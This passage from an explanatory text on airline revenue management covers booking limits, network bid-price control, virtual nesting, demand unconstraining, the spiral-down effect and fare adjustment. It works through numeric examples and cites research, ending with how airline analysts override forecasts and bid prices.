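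An airline could in principle set protection levels without forecasting. On the two-fare flight, demand for $400 seats should exceed the right protection level on about 62.5% of departures. If demand exceeds the current level more often than that, the airline should protect more seats, and if less often, fewer. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill extended this method to several fare classes and proved that its limits converge on the best ones. The proof assumes that demand follows the same pattern from one flight to the next, which is a strong assumption for an airline whose demand shifts with the seasons and with competitors' actions.

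### Why the rule suited automation

The three-fare example needs eight numbers: the capacity, the three fares, and the mean and standard deviation of demand for each of the top two classes. A flight with ten classes needs 29 numbers to set nine protection levels, and each level takes a few additions and one lookup on the bell curve. Even the airline with six million booking limits could recalculate them all by repeating this procedure.

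EMSRb's main advantage over the exact solution is that it is simple to program and easy to inspect. If the limit on the $150 class falls overnight, an analyst can trace the change to a particular fare or forecast, and any correction to a forecast goes through the same five steps. Speed is a weaker reason to prefer EMSRb, because the best limits for a single flight aren't hard to compute either, as Gallego and Topaloglu note.

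EMSR also worked with the reservations systems that airlines already had, because it produced booking limits that those systems could use. Van Ryzin and Talluri explain that such controls are built so deeply into the software that changing them can be expensive.

The calculation is hard to do by eye. Few people would guess that an airline expecting 20 customers at $400 should keep 18 seats for them if the next fare is $250, and 22 if it is $150. Van Ryzin and Talluri write that most people "are simply not good at" weighing risks of this kind, even after years of experience. Two analysts could easily choose different numbers for the same flight, and one analyst could choose differently on Monday and Friday, whereas a program always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

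*Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) emphasises that EMSR depends on demand estimates, which airlines usually derive from past bookings that have to be corrected for the times when a class was closed. If mean demand is estimated at 20 when it should be 30, the formula cannot detect the error and will repeat it every time it uses that estimate.

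## Controlling seats across connecting flights

EMSR sets limits for each flight separately, without accounting for a passenger's other flights. Suppose an airline charges $200 from Tulsa to its hub in Dallas, $180 from Dallas to Denver, and $300 for the whole trip. A through passenger pays more than a local passenger on either flight, but takes two seats that local passengers would have bought for a total of $380.

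Whether the airline should sell the $300 ticket depends on how full both flights will be. In this table, a busy flight is one that local passengers alone would fill.

| Tulsa–Dallas | Dallas–Denver | Local fares lost | Net gain from the $300 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | $0 | $300 |
| Busy | Quiet | $200 | $100 |
| Quiet | Busy | $180 | $120 |
| Busy | Busy | $380 | −$80 |

Single-flight limits can lead an airline to accept connecting passengers it should turn away, or to turn away ones it should accept. If the airline ranks passengers by ticket price, the $300 passenger comes first on each flight, and the airline loses $80 whenever both flights are busy. Ranking by fare class can cause the opposite mistake, because the $300 ticket might be a discount for the longer trip, in the same class as a $90 discount from Tulsa to Dallas. When the airline closes that class to protect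 seats for $200 customers, it also turns away the $300 passenger, even if the Denver flight is half empty. American avoided this mistake on its Chicago–Phoenix flight by keeping discounts open to passengers from New York.

A real network has far more than two flights. McGill and van Ryzin point out that each booking may displace others that would have displaced still others, and that most passengers need a return flight on a later date. One system they mention, for United, Lufthansa and SAS, covered 4,000 flights and 350,000 passenger itineraries a day.

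Frontier, which People Express later bought, had a mathematical model of its whole network by 1982. Such models gave each itinerary its own block of seats, with no nesting, and airlines used them for planning but not for daily seat control.

### Virtual nesting

American Airlines developed a more practical method, virtual nesting, in the 1980s. Hundreds of itineraries could cross a single flight, but reservations systems could open and close only a handful of classes on it. Virtual nesting fits the itineraries into those classes by grouping tickets according to their value to the airline instead of their conditions. The method was still popular when van Ryzin and Vulcano (2008), in *Computing Virtual Nesting Controls for Network Revenue Management Under Customer Choice Behavior*, described how it works:

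1. The airline estimates what each ticket (an itinerary at a particular fare) is worth on each flight it uses.
2. On each flight, it groups tickets of similar value into a virtual class. The same ticket may belong to a high class on one flight and a low class on another.
3. It sets nested protection levels for the virtual classes, as it would for ordinary fare classes on a single flight.
4. When a customer asks for an itinerary, the airline sells it only if the ticket's virtual class is open on every flight.

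The results depend on how the airline first values each ticket. If it uses the total price, it still prefers the $300 passenger on both flights and still loses $80 when both are busy. Dividing the $300 between the flights by a fixed rule, such as distance, undervalues the passenger when only one flight is busy, because the whole $300 should then count on that flight. That may be the Tulsa flight one day and the Denver flight another. Williamson tested several fixed ways of dividing fares in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Airline network seat inventory control* (1992), and found none that was reliable in general.

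Displacement-adjusted virtual nesting solves this by subtracting a *displacement cost* from the fare, which is the revenue the airline expects to lose on the passenger's other flights. If a seat from Dallas to Denver is worth $150, the through passenger is worth $300 − $150 = $150 on the Tulsa flight. If the Denver seat is worth only $40, the same passenger is worth $260.

| Value on the Tulsa flight | Denver seat worth $150 | Denver seat worth $40 |
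|---|---|---|
| Local passenger | $200 | $200 |
| Through passenger | $150 | $260 |

When demand for the Denver flight weakens, the through passenger therefore moves from a virtual class below the local passenger's to one above it. McGill and van Ryzin describe two 1988 simulation studies in which subtracting displacement costs was the best way to value tickets, though the studies' results for the other methods conflicted.

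An airline can try to estimate these costs by making an initial division of each connecting fare among its flights, running EMSR on each flight, using the results to divide the fares again, and repeating until the values settle. *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 1998) shows that this method can settle on the wrong values. In its example, three flights run in a line with one seat left on each. An early customer will offer $100 for either the first or the last flight. A later customer will offer $1,000 for the middle flight and one of its neighbours, with an equal chance of each. The method eventually assigns the whole $1,000 to the middle flight and values the outer seats at zero. The airline therefore sells an outer seat for $100 and has only an even chance of being able to serve the $1,000 customer. It earns $600 on average, but it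 would have earned $1,000 by refusing the early customer.

### Bid-price control

An airline can also do without classes by using bid-price control. Each leg has a bid price, the estimated value of its next seat, and the airline accepts a booking if the fare is at least the sum of the bid prices of its legs. Robert Simpson proposed the method at MIT in 1989, and Williamson developed it in her thesis.

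Suppose the bid price is $170 on the Tulsa flight and $150 on the Denver flight. The airline accepts a local passenger paying $200 on the Tulsa flight and one paying $180 on the Denver flight, but it refuses a through passenger paying $300, because the two bid prices add up to $320. If the Denver bid price falls to $40, the total falls to $210 and the airline accepts the through passenger as well.

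This is the same comparison as in displacement-adjusted virtual nesting, since $300 − $150 is less than $170 exactly when $300 is less than $170 + $150. But bid-price control is simpler to operate because it replaces all the nested limits on a flight with one number, which McGill and van Ryzin consider a very convincing advantage.

A bid price, unlike a booking limit, doesn't cap how many tickets the airline sells. With bid prices of $170 and $40 on two connecting flights, the airline would keep selling a $300 ticket for the trip until it changed the bid prices or ran out of seats.

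### Calculating bid prices with a linear program

Airlines have traditionally calculated bid prices with a deterministic linear program, which finds the most profitable mix of bookings if demand turns out exactly as forecast. For each ticket j, write rⱼ for its fare, E[Dⱼ] for expected remaining demand, and yⱼ for the number the airline plans to sell. Write xᵢ for the seats left on leg i, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if ticket j uses leg i and 0 otherwise. The program is:

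maximise Σⱼ rⱼyⱼ

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ xᵢ for every leg i, and 0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ E[Dⱼ] for every ticket j

The constraints mean that the airline can't sell more seats than it has on any leg, or more tickets than people are expected to want. Suppose both flights have 100 seats and the forecast is as follows:

| Ticket | Fare | Expected demand | Planned sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsa–Dallas | $200 | 70 | 60 |
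| Dallas–Denver | $180 | 60 | 60 |
| Tulsa–Denver | $300 | 50 | 40 |

The plan fills both flights and earns $34,800. A 41st through passenger would displace two local passengers and cost the airline $80. With only 39, one seat to Denver would be empty.

Solving the program also produces a *dual value* for each leg, which is the extra revenue the airline would earn from one more seat on that leg. The airline uses these values as bid prices. In the example, another seat from Tulsa to Dallas is worth $200, because the airline could sell it to one of the ten local customers it would otherwise refuse. Another seat from Dallas to Denver is worth only $100. The plan already includes every local customer to Denver, so the extra seat would go to a 41st through passenger, who would pay $300 but take a Tulsa seat from a local customer paying $200.

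These bid prices add up to exactly $300, so the airline accepts every through passenger who asks, although the plan includes only 40. If all 50 book before the local passengers and the airline never recalculates, it earns $34,000, or $800 less than planned.

If the airline recalculates bid prices after every sale, it limits the loss to $80. Once 41 through passengers have booked, each flight has 59 seats left, and local customers want all of them. The Denver bid price rises from $100 to $180, the two bid prices total $380, and the airline stops selling the through ticket. The airline also needs to lower bid prices when demand is weaker than expected, or it will refuse passengers for seats that then stay empty.

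The program's most serious weakness, according to Talluri and van Ryzin, is that it uses only average demand. If expected local demand to Denver drops from 60 to 40, total expected demand for that flight is 90 for 100 seats, so the bid price falls to zero. But actual demand might well exceed 100. If there is a one-in-four chance that someone will pay $180 for the last seat, that seat is worth an expected $45.

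When Williamson included uncertainty about demand in the program, it consistently earned less than the simple version. Her program set aside a separate block of seats for each type of ticket, so an unexpected passenger from one city couldn't use a seat that a passenger from another city had left free.

Dividing a flight's seats into separate blocks matters most at a hub. Suppose passengers from 25 cities connect to the same 110-seat flight, with an average of four from each city and a standard deviation of two, and all of them pay $300. If the airline could sell any seat to any of them, it would have a 16% chance of selling the last seat, so that seat would be worth $48. With a separate block for each city, the program estimates a 42% chance and a value of $126. The deterministic program values the seat at zero, which is also wrong, but its answer doesn't depend on how finely the airline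 divides its customers. *Mathematical programming for network revenue management revisited* (2002) also attributes the success of simple methods to nesting in the booking process.

### How close bid prices come to the best decisions

Talluri and van Ryzin proved that bid-price control, with the right bid prices, earns close to the maximum possible revenue when flights have many seats and sell many tickets. If seats and requests both quadruple, the upper limit on the percentage of revenue lost falls by half. Random changes in demand largely cancel out at that scale. The right bid prices can stay the same throughout the booking period, even though the mix of customers changes.

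An airline still has reason to recalculate, because the proof assumes that the forecast is correct. The proof also assumes that fares within a class vary a little, so that a bid price can separate customers who pay slightly more from those who pay slightly less. In the Tulsa example, where every through passenger pays exactly $300, fixed bid prices of $200 and $100 would lose money however large the aircraft.

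Bid prices can also fail when the forecasts are correct. In another of Talluri and van Ryzin's examples, two connecting flights have one seat left each, and the airline will receive at most two more requests. The first request has a 40% chance of coming from a through passenger paying $500 and, for each flight, a 30% chance of coming from a local passenger paying $250. The second has an 80% chance of coming from a through passenger paying $500, and there is a 20% chance that no second request arrives.

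Before the later request, the two empty seats are together worth $400 (80% of $500). The airline should therefore refuse $250 for either seat but accept $500 for both, which earns $440 on average. Bid prices can't produce this policy. The airline would refuse both local passengers only if each bid price were above $250, but the two would then total more than $500, and it would refuse the through passenger too. The best pair of bid prices earns $400 on average.

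The rule fails because the later customer needs both seats. Selling either one eliminates the chance of a $500 sale, so adding separate seat values counts the same loss twice. The error is large in this example because a single sale uses up a flight's entire remaining capacity, but Talluri and van Ryzin note that such failures can also occur when many seats are left.

A bid price can lead to the right decision without being a good estimate of a seat's value. For example, a bid price of zero works perfectly if the highest-paying customers always book first. But if a tour operator asks for 30 cheap seats that were not in the forecast, a bid price of zero would let the airline accept any offer, even though those seats might otherwise have gone to people paying more. To judge the request, the airline needs to know what the seats are worth.

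### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming could in principle give the best decision for every request. The calculation starts at departure, when unsold seats are worth nothing, and works backwards. Write Vₜ(x) for the most revenue the airline can expect with t booking periods left and seats x remaining across the network. If a customer offers fare r for an itinerary that uses seats A, the airline should accept when

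r ≥ Vₜ₋₁(x) − Vₜ₋₁(x − A)

The right-hand side is the revenue the airline would give up by no longer having those seats to sell. It covers the itinerary as a whole, so it avoids the double counting in the two-seat example.

However, the airline needs a separate value for every combination of seats remaining. Two 100-seat flights have 10,201 combinations, and ten such flights have more than 100 billion billion. Practical methods therefore approximate the calculation. Topaloglu and Kunnumkal, in *New Methods to Compute Dynamic Bid-Prices in Network Revenue Management*, look for alternatives to the deterministic program's bid prices. If an airline stores bid prices in a table by time remaining and seats left, the price can rise as soon as someone books, without waiting for the next full calculation.

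Ata and Akan prove in *On Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management* that a slightly modified form of bid-price control can bring revenue as close to the maximum as the airline likes. They also show that the ideal value of a seat follows a martingale, meaning its expected value tomorrow equals its value today. If an airline's bid prices usually fall between the first calculation and departure, that suggests the airline sets them too high at the start.

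### What network control gains and costs

Williamson compared network methods with single-flight control in simulations based on real airline data, both for a hub and for flights with several stops. Network control added no revenue when the average load factor, the share of seats filled, was below about 85%. Above that level, it could raise revenue by 2–4%. This fits the example, since a through passenger displaces nobody on a flight that leaves with empty seats. An airline with a lower yearly average may still gain on its busiest days.

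The gain is over single-flight limits that already worked well, so it doesn't include the benefit of having booking limits at all. The deterministic program, with tickets ranked by their fares and the dual values of their legs, was one of the most consistent methods. On some networks, some simpler methods that controlled each flight separately but accounted for connecting passengers also did well. An airline might therefore get much of the benefit without replacing its whole system, although the gain also depends on how competitors respond.

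Airlines can improve network control by accounting for how customers choose, as well as by optimizing better. Van Ryzin and Vulcano put typical gains from better optimization at 1–3%. They then kept virtual nesting but changed the protection levels to allow for buy-down and for customers switching between flights. Using booking data from a large US airline, they estimated that this change would raise revenue by 10% over the last week before departure. The estimate comes from a model rather than a trial, but it suggests that an airline with a good network method can still lose a great deal of revenue by misjudging how its customers choose.

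Network control needs much more detailed forecasts. Suppose passengers on 30 flights into a hub can connect to any of 30 departing flights. There are 900 possible connections and 60 local trips. With ten fare classes, the airline needs 9,600 forecasts instead of the 600 it would need to control each flight separately. If each aircraft has 100 seats, the flights can carry at most 6,000 passengers, so the average forecast is for less than one person.

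Many of these itineraries have almost no passengers in the booking history. The airline can't ignore them, because together they bring in substantial revenue, and some are long trips with high fares. McGill and van Ryzin see no alternative to forecasting such itineraries in groups and using an average fare for each group. Williamson also designed network methods to use grouped forecasts.

The airline also needs better connections to the companies that sell its tickets. A travel agent's system that stores only a list of open classes for each flight can't determine whether Tulsa to Denver is available at $300, so it has to send the whole itinerary to the airline to check. If an agent can reserve the two flights separately, as though for local passengers, and then price them as one trip, the airline sells a ticket it meant to refuse. Virtual nesting is easier to introduce because it can use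 the reservations system's existing classes.

### Why bid prices are hard to check

An analyst can check a single-flight booking limit by eye, because it depends only on that flight's forecast, fares and capacity. A network bid price, however, can change even when nothing about its own flight has. If the local fare from Tulsa to Dallas rises from $200 to $220 in the linear program, the bid price from Dallas to Denver falls from $100 to $80, because a through passenger who takes an extra Denver seat now displaces a Tulsa–Dallas passenger paying $220. An analyst responsible for the Denver flight would see the same seats, fares and forecasts as the day before. The cause is easy to find with two flights, but at a hub, hundreds of itineraries may affect a single bid price, and each also depends on bid prices elsewhere.

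The size of a change in a bid price is also a poor guide to its importance. Talluri and van Ryzin show that when every passenger uses the same two flights, only the sum of the bid prices matters. The program could return $170 and $150 one day and $300 and $20 the next without changing any decisions. On a flight with fares of $150 and $250, any bid price between them closes the cheaper class and leaves the other open, so a rise from $160 to $240 has no effect on sales. A rise from $249 to $251, however, closes the $250 class.

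Connecting flights also make unusual demand harder to find. If a festival in Denver brings eight extra passengers from Tulsa on a connecting route, bookings rise by eight on both flights, which may look like ordinary variation on each. Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues studied this problem in *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021), using simulations and data from the German railway Deutsche Bahn. Experts there estimated that they could reasonably adjust less than 1% of forecasts. The researchers' program groups legs with similar booking patterns, checks each group for unusual demand, and gives analysts a ranked list of departures to review. It found unusual demand more accurately than methods that examined each leg separately.

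Bid prices make it easy to explain why the airline refused a booking. It might have turned down a $300 fare, for example, because the two seats were worth $320. But an analyst who thinks $320 is wrong may not know which flight or forecast to correct. Changing a bid price by hand affects every itinerary that uses the flight. If an analyst raised the Denver bid price from $40 to $140, the airline would still accept the local passenger at $180 but would refuse the through passenger from Tulsa.

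## Forecasting demand when booking limits hide part of it

Airlines have several ways to forecast demand from bookings on earlier flights, and they use these forecasts to set booking limits and bid prices. *Exponential smoothing* averages past departures and gives the most weight to recent ones. *Pickup forecasting* starts with the bookings a flight already has and adds the number that similar flights gained from that point on. If a flight has 12 bookings four weeks before departure and similar flights usually gained another 9, the forecast is 21.

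It is hard to say which method is best. *Passenger Demand Forecasting In Scheduled Transportation* (Banerjee, Morton and Akartunalı, 2019) reviewed 120 works on the subject and concluded that researchers describe and test their methods too inconsistently to build on one another's results. Airlines also usually have no record of the people who wanted a class after it had closed, which is a problem for every method.

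### Estimating the missing demand

Suppose an airline closes a $250 class whenever it reaches 20 bookings, and the last five departures sold 20, 20, 14, 17 and 20. The average, 18.2, is too low as an estimate of demand because it counts demand on the three flights that reached the limit as exactly 20, when the airline knows only that it was at least 20. Leaving out those three flights makes the error worse, because the other two average only 15.5.

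Estimating what demand would have been had no class closed is called *unconstraining*. One common method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between estimating the missing demand and recalculating the average. If demand follows a bell curve, the first round works like this:

1. Start with the recorded bookings, which have a mean of 18.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4.
2. Calculate average demand on flights where it exceeds 20. The limit is (20 − 18.2) / 2.4 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, values beyond that point average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate is 18.2 + 1.33 × 2.4 = 21.4.
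3. Replace each 20 with 21.4. The new mean is (21.4 + 21.4 + 14 + 17 + 21.4) / 5 = 19.0.
4. Recalculate the standard deviation, allowing for the uncertainty in the three estimates. It rises to 3.2.

The second round starts from these new figures and raises the mean to 19.5. After many rounds the mean settles at about 20.9 and the standard deviation at 5.1. If the next class down costs $150, Littlewood's rule would protect 18 seats for this class based on the recorded bookings and 20 based on the corrected figures.

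The result depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, because the airline has never observed demand above 20. Five flights are also very few to estimate from.

There are several alternatives, some of them simpler:

- *Averaging* fills in closed periods from open ones. Popescu and Boatright (2022) teach it alongside EM in *Demand Unconstraining Methods*. One version raises a closed flight's bookings to the average of the open flights, if that is higher. Here the open flights average 15.5, so the version changes nothing.
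- *The booking curve method* scales up the bookings made before the class closed. If it closed two weeks before departure, when open flights usually have 80% of their bookings, the estimate is 20 / 0.8 = 25.
- *The pickup method* adds the bookings that open flights usually gain after that point. If they gain four, the estimate is 24.
- *Projection detruncation* resembles EM but can use the median of the demand above the limit instead of the mean. In the first round that gives 21.1 instead of 21.4.

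Researchers usually compare these methods on simulated bookings, because they know the true demand only when they simulate it. *Evaluation of Unconstraining Methods in Airlines' Revenue Management Systems* tests eight of them this way. In *A comparison of unconstraining methods to improve revenue management systems*, a newly proposed method beat the others on two of three simulated data sets.

### The spiral-down effect

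Unconstraining estimates how many customers the airline turned away, but it doesn't correct for buy-down. If someone who would have paid $400 buys a $150 ticket, the airline records one more customer at $150. The $400 class was open the whole time, so there is no closed period to correct.

Buy-down can make each forecast worse than the last. While cheap seats are on sale, fewer people buy expensive ones. The airline then forecasts less high-fare demand, protects fewer seats for it, and leaves more cheap seats on sale for the next flight. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed this loop, called the spiral-down effect, in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

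In a student thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Eijken (2009) works through an example based on theirs. A flight has 60 seats and two fares, $400 and $100. Exactly 50 people want to travel each time. All of them would pay $400 but buy the $100 ticket if they can.

The airline starts by protecting all 60 seats for the $400 fare, and 50 people pay it. It concludes that high-fare demand is 50, so on the second flight it protects 50 seats and offers the other ten at $100. Ten people buy those, and only 40 pay $400. At these fares, Littlewood's rule protects enough seats to cover high-fare demand on three flights out of four, so the airline keeps protecting 50 seats until it has recorded high-fare demand of 40 on three quarters of its flights. On the fifth flight it protects only 40 seats, and 20 people travel for $100.

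| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $400 | Sold at $100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | $17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | $11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | $8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | $5,000 |

A daily flight would lose three quarters of its revenue in less than nine months, even though its customers were willing to pay as much as before. Unconstraining the demand data wouldn't help, because the airline never turns anyone away.

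The loop can also run upwards if there are more customers than seats. Suppose 70 people want this flight and the airline protects 50 seats for $400 tickets. Ten people buy at $100, and the remaining 60 ask for a $400 ticket. If the airline counts only the 50 it sold, it will keep protecting 50 seats. Unconstraining does help here, because an airline that knows about all 60 requests will protect more seats next time.

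When the lower fare is more than half the higher one, Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats than average high-fare demand, as on the flight where an airline expecting 20 customers protected 18. If the airline then sells about as many high-fare tickets as it protected, its next forecast will be lower and it will protect even fewer seats. Eijken, following Cooper and colleagues, shows that protection keeps falling in a model of this kind.

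An airline can do worse by updating its forecast than by leaving a wrong one alone. In a 2004 conference paper with the same title as the later article, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello considered a 100-seat flight whose lower fare is 70% of the higher one. On average, 50 people will buy only the cheap ticket, 50 will buy whichever is cheapest, and 50 will buy only the expensive one, and they arrive in that order. The airline wrongly believes that there are two groups of 75, one for each fare. It protects 70 seats for the higher fare, when the best number is 95.

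At fares of $100 and $70, the flight would earn roughly $9,100 with 70 seats protected and $9,650 with 95. But when the airline updated its forecast from sales, protection fell to zero, the worst possible level, at which the flight would earn only about $7,100.

Some practitioners already knew about the problem. Andrew Boyd, senior scientist at the revenue management company PROS, described a "cyclic interaction of forecasting and optimization" in the abstract of his talk *Demand and Demand Models in Revenue Management Applications*. He also warned of substantial losses when a demand model doesn't match how customers behave.

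The problem grew after 2000, as low-cost airlines with few ticket conditions expanded and older airlines simplified their own fares. *Optimization of mixed fare structures* (Fiig, Isler and colleagues, 2010) describes independent demand between fare classes as a "questionable yet tolerable assumption" until then. With fewer conditions, business travellers could easily buy the cheap tickets.

### Forecasting what customers would pay

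To stop the spiral, an airline can forecast how many people would buy at each price if that price were the lowest on offer. Suppose half of the people who would pay $150 would also pay $250, and a fifth would pay $400. If a past flight sold 60 tickets at $150, the airline can forecast 12 customers at $400, even though it sold nothing at that fare. If another flight sold 30 tickets with $250 as its lowest fare, the airline can infer that 60 people would have paid $150 and again forecast 12 at $400, so the forecast no longer falls just because the cheap class was open.

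This is the idea behind *Q-forecasting*, which Belobaba and Craig Hopperstad presented in 2004. It assumes that every customer buys the cheapest ticket available. But some customers want a refundable ticket or other conditions, so an airline can forecast them separately and add the two forecasts together in a *hybrid forecast*. Someone who pays $400 while a $150 ticket is available probably belongs to this second group.

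The half and the fifth are difficult to estimate. A sale at $150 doesn't show whether the customer would have paid $400. The airline has to compare flights on which the cheap class was open with flights on which it was closed, and these may differ in other ways, since airlines usually close cheap classes on their busiest flights.

### Fare adjustment

Even with a good forecast, an airline can open too many cheap seats if it counts the entire discount fare as a gain and ignores buy-down. Fiig and colleagues subtract the revenue lost to buy-down from the fare before calculating booking limits or comparing the fare with a bid price.

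Write Qₖ for the number of tickets the airline would sell with fare k as its lowest, and TRₖ for the resulting revenue. Fare k − 1 is the next one up. The adjusted fare is:

adjusted fare = (TRₖ − TRₖ₋₁) / (Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁)

This is the extra revenue from opening the class, divided by the number of extra passengers. Fiig and colleagues give an example with six fares and no conditions, so everyone buys the cheapest ticket on sale:

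| Lowest fare on sale | Passengers | Revenue without a seat limit | Adjusted fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | $37,486 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 | 42.1 | $42,167 | $428 |
| $800 | 56.9 | $45,536 | $228 |
| $600 | 76.8 | $46,100 | $28 |
| $400 | 103.7 | $41,486 | −$172 |
| $200 | 140.0 | $28,000 | −$372 |

Lowering the cheapest fare from $1,200 to $1,000 gains the airline about 11 passengers and $4,681, or $428 per extra passenger. Lowering it from $600 to $400 adds 27 passengers but loses the airline more than $4,600. The airline should therefore never sell the $400 ticket, even if the aircraft will otherwise leave with empty seats.

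The airline can keep its existing optimization program and enter the adjusted fares and matching demand. Under bid-price control with a bid price of $100, it would sell at $800, where the adjusted fare is $228, but not at $600, where it is $28. With virtual nesting, it subtracts both the cost of buy-down and the displacement cost on connecting flights from the fare.

EMSRb-MR, the adjusted version of EMSRb mentioned in section 3, works the same way. Ordinary EMSRb treats each fare's customers as a separate group. On a 100-seat aircraft in this example, it would allow up to 46 sales at $600 or less, while EMSRb-MR would allow up to 16, with none at $400 or $200.

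Fiig and colleagues tested these remedies in the Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator (PODS), a model of competing airlines. Two airlines sold tickets without conditions, and only the first changed its methods:

| First airline's method | Its revenue | Its seats filled | Rival's revenue | Rival's seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forecast | 100.0 | 85.5% | 100.0 | 84.4% |
| Willingness-to-pay forecast | 110.0 | 84.8% | 102.0 | 85.5% |
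| The same forecast with fare adjustment | 120.3 | 68.5% | 114.0 | 93.1% |

The forecast alone raised revenue by 10%, and fare adjustment roughly doubled that gain. But these figures compare the new methods with a standard system already affected by spiral-down, and the rival never changed its methods, as a real competitor might. The first airline also flew with nearly a third of its seats empty, which would worry managers who judge flights by how full they are.

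An airline could also change EMSRb to account for customers who switch to a higher fare when a lower one closes. In Eijken's simulations, this weakened the spiral but didn't eliminate it. He adds that stopping the spiral shouldn't be the main goal. An airline that never changed its protection levels would have no spiral, but those levels could still be wrong.

### Forecast accuracy and revenue

Weatherford and Belobaba (2002), in *Revenue impacts of fare input and demand forecast accuracy in airline yield management*, simulated EMSR-type rules with errors in the demand forecasts and fare inputs. They found, as earlier studies had, that forecast accuracy mattered most, but in some cases the airline earned more when its estimate of average demand or average fares was wrong.

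This can happen, for example, when an error in the forecast offsets an error in the rule. On the three-fare flight in section 3, EMSRb protected 50 seats from the $150 class when the best number was 51. If the airline had forecast 31 customers at $250 instead of the correct 30, EMSRb would have protected 51, so the less accurate forecast would have given a very slightly better limit.

Buy-down can make the difference much larger. On Kleywegt and colleagues' flight, 50 people on average will buy only the expensive ticket. If the airline forecasts 50, Littlewood's rule protects 46 seats and the flight earns about $8,400. If it forecasts 100, the rule protects 95 seats, the number that maximizes revenue, and the flight earns about $9,650. The higher forecast overstates how many people will buy only the expensive ticket, but it happens to include everyone who would buy it if the cheap one were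 gone.

An analyst's forecast adjustment can therefore reduce accuracy and still raise revenue, or improve accuracy and lower revenue. This isn't a reason for airlines to inflate their forecasts routinely, because a high forecast leaves seats empty when few customers would pay more.

Accuracy is also hard to measure. Cleophas (2009) points out in *Simulation-Based Analysis of Forecast Performance Evaluations for Airline Revenue Management*, a dissertation written in cooperation with Lufthansa, that airlines often judge a forecast against bookings that the forecast itself influenced. By the end of Eijken's example, the airline forecasts no customers at $400 and offers every seat at $100. It then sells nothing at $400, so the forecast looks perfect even though revenue is as low as it can get.

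Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman (2019), in *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?*, proposed a measure of forecast accuracy that accounts for which fare classes were open when people booked. For example, an airline might forecast 60 bookings at $150 if that class is open, and 30 at $250 if it is closed. It would compare the first forecast only with bookings made while the $150 class was open, and the second only with bookings made while it was closed.

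They proved, under what they call mild assumptions, that an airline maximises revenue by minimising this kind of error. In their simulations, overestimating or underestimating customers' price sensitivity by 10% cost up to about 1% of revenue, and a 20% error cost up to 4%.

An airline could instead choose limits that still earn reasonably good revenue when the forecast is wrong. *Single-Leg Revenue Management with Advice* (2022) gives a method for setting protection levels that balances revenue under an accurate forecast against revenue under an inaccurate one. Guarding more against a bad forecast may reduce revenue when the forecast is good, so the airline still has to decide how far to trust its booking history. That decision became much harder in 2020, when past bookings suddenly stopped being useful for predicting demand.

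## What analysts change, and how their job is organised

An analyst who thinks a flight is selling too cheaply can raise the demand forecast, raise the bid price, or close a cheap class. Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar (2020), in *Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems*, describe how analysts at one large airline use these and other overrides. The unnamed airline controls ticket sales for more than 6,000 departures a day. During the study, it was replacing its revenue management system and changing how it divided work among analysts. The researchers call the system symbiotic because people couldn't make the decisions for that many flights by hand and, in practice, the software doesn't work without people.

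### How the researchers studied the airline

One of the researchers took the airline's training courses and worked there as an analyst for three months, managing the optimization and the classes on sale for one itinerary. She then spent more than a year in the IT department that was preparing the new system. Another researcher had led training events at the airline for four years. The researchers interviewed four analysts with 2 to 16 years of experience, two from pricing and forecasting and two who adjusted the optimization and the classes on sale. They also read user guides and internal presentations, and discussed them with the head of revenue management IT.

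This gave the researchers a good view of what analysts can change and why. They did not count overrides or compare revenue, so the study provides little evidence of how often analysts make changes or whether the airline earns more as a result. They also conducted only four interviews, all at one company. They asked what analysts expected from their future jobs, so praise for the new organisation is partly a prediction.

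### From the forecast to the sale

The airline sells a class only if its adjusted fare, which allows for buy-down, is higher than the bid price. Analysts can intervene before, during and after that comparison:

| What the analyst changes | What the change affects | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast for a new route | That itinerary | The route's own sales history, or any change below |
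| Demand forecast | Bid prices, and so every itinerary sharing the flight | Changes to bid prices, adjusted fares or open classes |
| Bid price | Every itinerary using the leg | Changes to adjusted fares or open classes |
| Adjusted fare | One itinerary at one point of sale | A higher bid price, or closing the class |
| Overbooking limit | Total seats for sale on the leg | Blocking classes on the leg |
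| Open classes | One leg, whatever the itinerary | No later step |
| Booking history | Forecasts for later flights | Later forecast adjustments |

A new route has no booking history, so an analyst chooses an existing route where customers should behave similarly. The system forecasts from that route's sales until the new one has enough of its own. A poor choice may take time to notice. If the analyst models a holiday route on a business route, the system will protect seats for late bookings that don't come, and the airline will record few cheap bookings partly because it kept the cheap classes closed.

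On established routes, analysts adjust forecasts over three time spans. They can change the seasonal pattern, mark an event such as a trade fair or a school holiday, or raise or lower the underlying level of demand when a competitor enters the market. When they mark an event, they can enter just its dates, or also how much demand will change and how customers will respond to prices.

The forecasting analysts told Schütze and colleagues that they found it hard to judge whether a forecast was right and how the system would react if they changed it. After changing a forecast, they couldn't be certain what would have happened without the change.

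Knowing how many forecasts to change is also hard. For connecting passengers like those going to the Denver festival in section 4, Rennie and colleagues compare three responses. A cautious analyst raises only the forecasts for local passengers on each affected leg. An aggressive analyst raises the forecast for every itinerary that uses any of those legs, including trips to cities with no festival. The compromise is to raise the local forecasts and the forecast for the one itinerary that spans the whole group of connected legs.

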